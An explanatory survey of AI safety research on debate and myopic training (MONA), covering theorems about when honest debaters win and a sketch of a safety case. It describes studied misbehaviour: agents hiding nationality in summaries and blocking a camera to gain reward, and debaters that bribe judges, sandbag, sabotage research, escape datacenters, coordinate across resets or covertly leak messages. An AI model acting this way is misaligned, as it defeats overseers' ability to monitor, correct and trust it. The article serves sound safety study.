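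In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on them using only its summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

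The third experiment comes closest to a test of the tiptoe approach. In a simple grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. It can earn more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to cheat in this way. When they made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it succeeded without cheating. The researchers could find this safe range by looking for cheating, but that method is much riskier when the cheating is a takeover.

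Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the data released for this grid world. Agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good behavior. The best of these agents never cheated, but this is weak evidence of safety because it did the task only 11.9% of the time. The agents may have had too little training, since Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

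For debate, the main difficulty is deciding what to base approval on. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after another model finished the loan task, the cheating came back. A debate's verdict is also an outcome, so approving a debater's first statement according to who eventually wins gives the debater a long horizon again. Without using the verdict, the overseer has to guess which rebuttals the statement would survive, which debate was supposed to find out by letting an opponent try.

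MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. The researchers therefore recommend making each step too small for an agent to do unacceptable damage, but they admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system. MONA may also reduce performance, because agents won't learn brilliant strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. The researchers don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

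### Cohen's later work

Cohen has continued to treat interference with reward as a general problem. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that no observation can show an agent whether its reward represents people's satisfaction or is itself the goal, so an advanced agent may decide to take control of the reward. They list myopia as a possible remedy but also discuss their concerns about it. In a University of Oxford summary, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents to which the paper's assumptions don't apply.

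One option is to train systems without any reward. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. But these systems don't try to win, which debate requires its debaters to do.

Another approach is to keep the reward and make the agent avoid novelty. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a very low reward, −L. Suppose L is 99 and the agent's expected reward is 0.9. A new scheme with a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −99 has an expected value of 0, so the agent rejects it. If the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI. It also consults mentors at random, with a probability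 that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also prove that it never causes a new kind of event before a mentor has done so, provided that a short enough computer program could recognize the event. Such a debater therefore wouldn't be the first to get a judge to run a takeover program, if a short enough program could recognize that event. The guarantee might not cover a subtler trick. No computer could run this idealized agent exactly, so the result can guide the design of debaters but doesn't provide a way to build one.

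## Later theory on when honest answers win

A lab that kept its debaters from taking over would still have to find out whether their answers were true. Cohen set this question aside, but most theoretical work on debate is about it. Researchers usually treat debate as a game and ask whether the debater with the true answer wins when both play as well as they can.

### Truth needs enough time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measure a debate by its *debate error*, which is the gap between the winning answer and the true one. To find out when the error is zero, they study a simple game called *feature debate*. The world is a long list of facts, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one fact at a time, N facts each. They have no reason to lie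 about a fact, because the judge can check one. At the end the judge calculates b, the expected value of the number given the revealed facts. Alice's payoff is

|b − B| − |b − A|,

where A is her answer and B is Bob's. The game is zero-sum, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Suppose there are four lamps, each as likely to be on as off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on (1 for yes, 0 for no). The true answer is yes. Alice says 1 and Bob says 0.5. If each debater has four turns, Alice reveals all four lamps, the judge's belief becomes 1, and her payoff is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If each has three turns, she can reveal three lamps, while Bob talks about unrelated facts. The fourth lamp could still make the count odd or even, so the judge's belief stays at 0.5. Alice's payoff is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the debate error is 0.5.

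Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate always reaches the true answer if that answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as 1.

A liar can also waste the honest debater's time by raising unlikely problems that have equally unlikely solutions. In the vacation example, if the liar says the passport might arrive late, the honest debater has to spend a turn bringing up an expedited service. A few more problems like this can use up the whole debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple warning sign. If reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes their payoffs a lot, the outcome probably doesn't reflect the truth.

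### Flaws that nobody can find

In feature debate, both debaters know every fact. Real debaters have limited computing power, which allows what Barnes and Christiano in 2020 called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that fails if any step is wrong. One step is wrong, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob may know from other evidence that the claim is false, but the rules require him to challenge a particular step. If he picks one at random, Alice wins 99% of the time, so training reinforces her use of such arguments. Being sure of finding the error would require the exhaustive checking that debate was meant to avoid.

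When Alice miscounted the primes below 16, Bob could always tell which half of her count was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game in which he can't. In this game, x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but there is no known quick way to find its factors, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere, but he would have to factor x to challenge the right interval.

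### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to evaluate. Bob reads it and names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, Bob goes through all 100 steps, so he finds the error as long as he can recognize it.

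The proof treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that returns an answer to any question. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs computing time on the order of T log T, and the number of questions the human judge must answer doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Another theorem treats each human judgment as random, because people often disagree. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she thinks it has a clear flaw, and she estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, the lab asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

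This version also assumes that small errors don't add up to a large one. If every probability along the way changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, where K is a constant. Under that assumption, the judge reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and the lab can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

A constant number of questions can still be large. For K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgments to settle one objection. The theorem limits how the number of judgments grows with the length of the argument, so it doesn't show that the method is practical today.

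The more basic limitation is that the debaters must be able to write down the whole argument and accurately predict how people would judge each step. A programmer would have to document every part of a program in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The original proposal was meant to handle arguments far too long to write out in full.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to work out how little the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation with a million logic gates. Bob needs 20 bits to name the gate he disputes, and the judge reads 3 more for that gate's output and two inputs, so the judge can settle the debate after reading 23 bits. But this result assumes all-powerful debaters, who can find any flaw.

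### Probabilities instead of a flaw

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges whether the remaining subclaim is true. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and she gains more the further off it was.

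In the 100-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then gives each step a probability of 99% and the whole claim a probability of 0%. To profit, Alice has to find a step for which 99% is a bad estimate, but she doesn't know where the error is either. If she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01, so her expected gain is zero.

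But Bob can give the same numbers even when all 100 steps are right. An honest Alice can then pick any step and say that 99% is too low, but this earns her only 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some reasonably small ρ. When all 100 steps have to be right, ρ is 100. A majority vote is much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, at least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

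The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, provided she has a stable argument and can answer all her own subclaims correctly. Here d is the depth to which the argument can split. The theorem also shows that if Alice often answers falsely, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff well below that while using only moderately more computing power than she does. So if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response, her best strategy is to answer correctly on almost all questions.

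Only an honest Alice needs a stable argument. Without one she may lose, but a dishonest Alice with an unstable argument still loses, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The extra computation Bob needs also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor exceeds a billion at ten subclaims, so Alice has to split her claim into a few pieces at a time. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the verdict on any one of them may be wrong.

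The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found it and repaired the theorem.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining subclaim.

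Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding a false claim. If she had listed only 50, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only one in 50. The rules let him reject that argument as too fragile.

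Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the papers, but not which papers are false. A standard optimization method then gives him ρ and the probability of picking each subclaim. He catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions of the debate give a 95% chance of catching it. With 99 subclaims in each round, checking everything would mean checking about 970,000 subclaims.

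This guarantee holds for every question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy no matter what the other does, which should make training easier than it would be if Bob had to adapt to Alice.

The 100-step argument is still a problem. Its ρ is 100, so the lab can either reject it, even if every step is right, or raise the limit to 100 and catch an error in as few as 1% of debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d human judgments, already known or newly requested, to find the flaw.

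### What the payoffs leave out

In all these models the judge is fixed, like the function H in the 2018 paper. In feature debate, the payoff depends on the answers, the revealed facts and the result of the judge's check. In doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate, it depends on the question, the messages, the human-judgment oracle and some random draws. Li and colleagues check Alice's last answer against the same kind of oracle. The payoff therefore depends on more than the messages, but nothing Alice writes can change how the oracle answers or who hands out the reward.

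So these models don't include the takeover Cohen describes, and the theorems neither refute nor confirm his argument. The papers on doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate don't cite his post.

Kovařík and Carey came closest to including the danger, a year before Cohen's post. They list "dangerous experiments" as a possible extension of their model. These are checks by the judge that sometimes bypass the debate and set the payoffs directly. Running Alice's script to look up the passport office would be one. They also mention debaters who exploit a software bug or who bribe or threaten the judge, and note that a threat only has to be believed to work. They don't analyze any of these cases.

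The protocols might still make a judge harder to manipulate, because the judge reads so little. To check a million logic gates, the judge needs 23 bits, only slightly more than the 18 bits in one word from Cohen's chatbot. But a human judge would have to read a whole step of an argument in ordinary language, which leaves more room for persuasion than a logic gate does.

### From theorems to a safety case

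A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch from the UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is about a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
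2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small after the company starts using the system.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support claim 2. For claim 1, the sketch calls for *exploration guarantees*. A model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy during training so that training never reinforces it, for instance by withholding a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards in this way. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she wasn't holding back. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

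Claim 3 relies on *online training*, in which training continues while the system is in use. The debaters argue about the agent's answers and actions, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results. A model that had only pretended to be honest during the original training would therefore still face the same incentives.

For claim 4, the agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours and send back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacenter. The company uses the paper only if it passes several debates. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and effective sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run then contains one bad action, which is too few for sabotage, but an agent that could concentrate its bad actions might commit 20 in one run and none in the next 19, with the same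 average. This is one reason the runs must not be able to coordinate, and UK AISI admits that the agent might interfere with the reset or coordinate in some other way.

The sketch covers a wider range of dangers than the theorems do. A separate copy of the system talks to the researchers but can't run code, and a full safety case would have to show that it won't persuade or blackmail them into giving it more freedom. The agent might also escape from the datacenter or tamper with the safety measures, for example by disabling online training. These dangers are similar to the ones Cohen describes, though the sketch doesn't cite his post and works through only the case of research sabotage. If one message could get a researcher to run a takeover program, a single error would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and claim 4 would be false. UK AISI doesn't think anyone can make a strong case along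 these lines with current techniques.

### Honest debaters with another aim

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who wins honestly while also pursuing another goal. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, and proves it with accurate evidence. She chooses evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, as Alice wanted.

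In their model, Alice maximizes

Φ + λΨ,

where Φ measures how well she does in the debate, Ψ measures how far she achieves her hidden aim, and λ is the weight she gives to that aim. They apply this to doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at every step and the judge tolerates small errors. She can shift all her numbers slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message she wants to convey. For K = 1, they prove that shifts of less than 1/2,400 have almost no effect on her chance of winning, while the message becomes clearer with every step.

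This method leaks information slowly. With shifts that small, their formula guarantees a substantial leak only after roughly six million steps. A debater who argues in ordinary language has much more freedom, as the bridge example shows, but the theorem doesn't measure that freedom.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's numbers drift in one direction over many steps. Because random errors tend to cancel out while a deliberate shift doesn't, Bob can detect smaller shifts by looking at a longer stretch of the debate. Their proof covers shifts of 1/2,400 once Bob can look back over about 256 steps. This remedy requires the judge to do more checking.

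Holland and colleagues don't cite Cohen's post either, and his sealed room wouldn't solve their problem. The room works on a debater that wants only to win, but one that also cares about what people believe would still have a reason to plant beliefs in the judge, who will eventually leave the room and still hold them.
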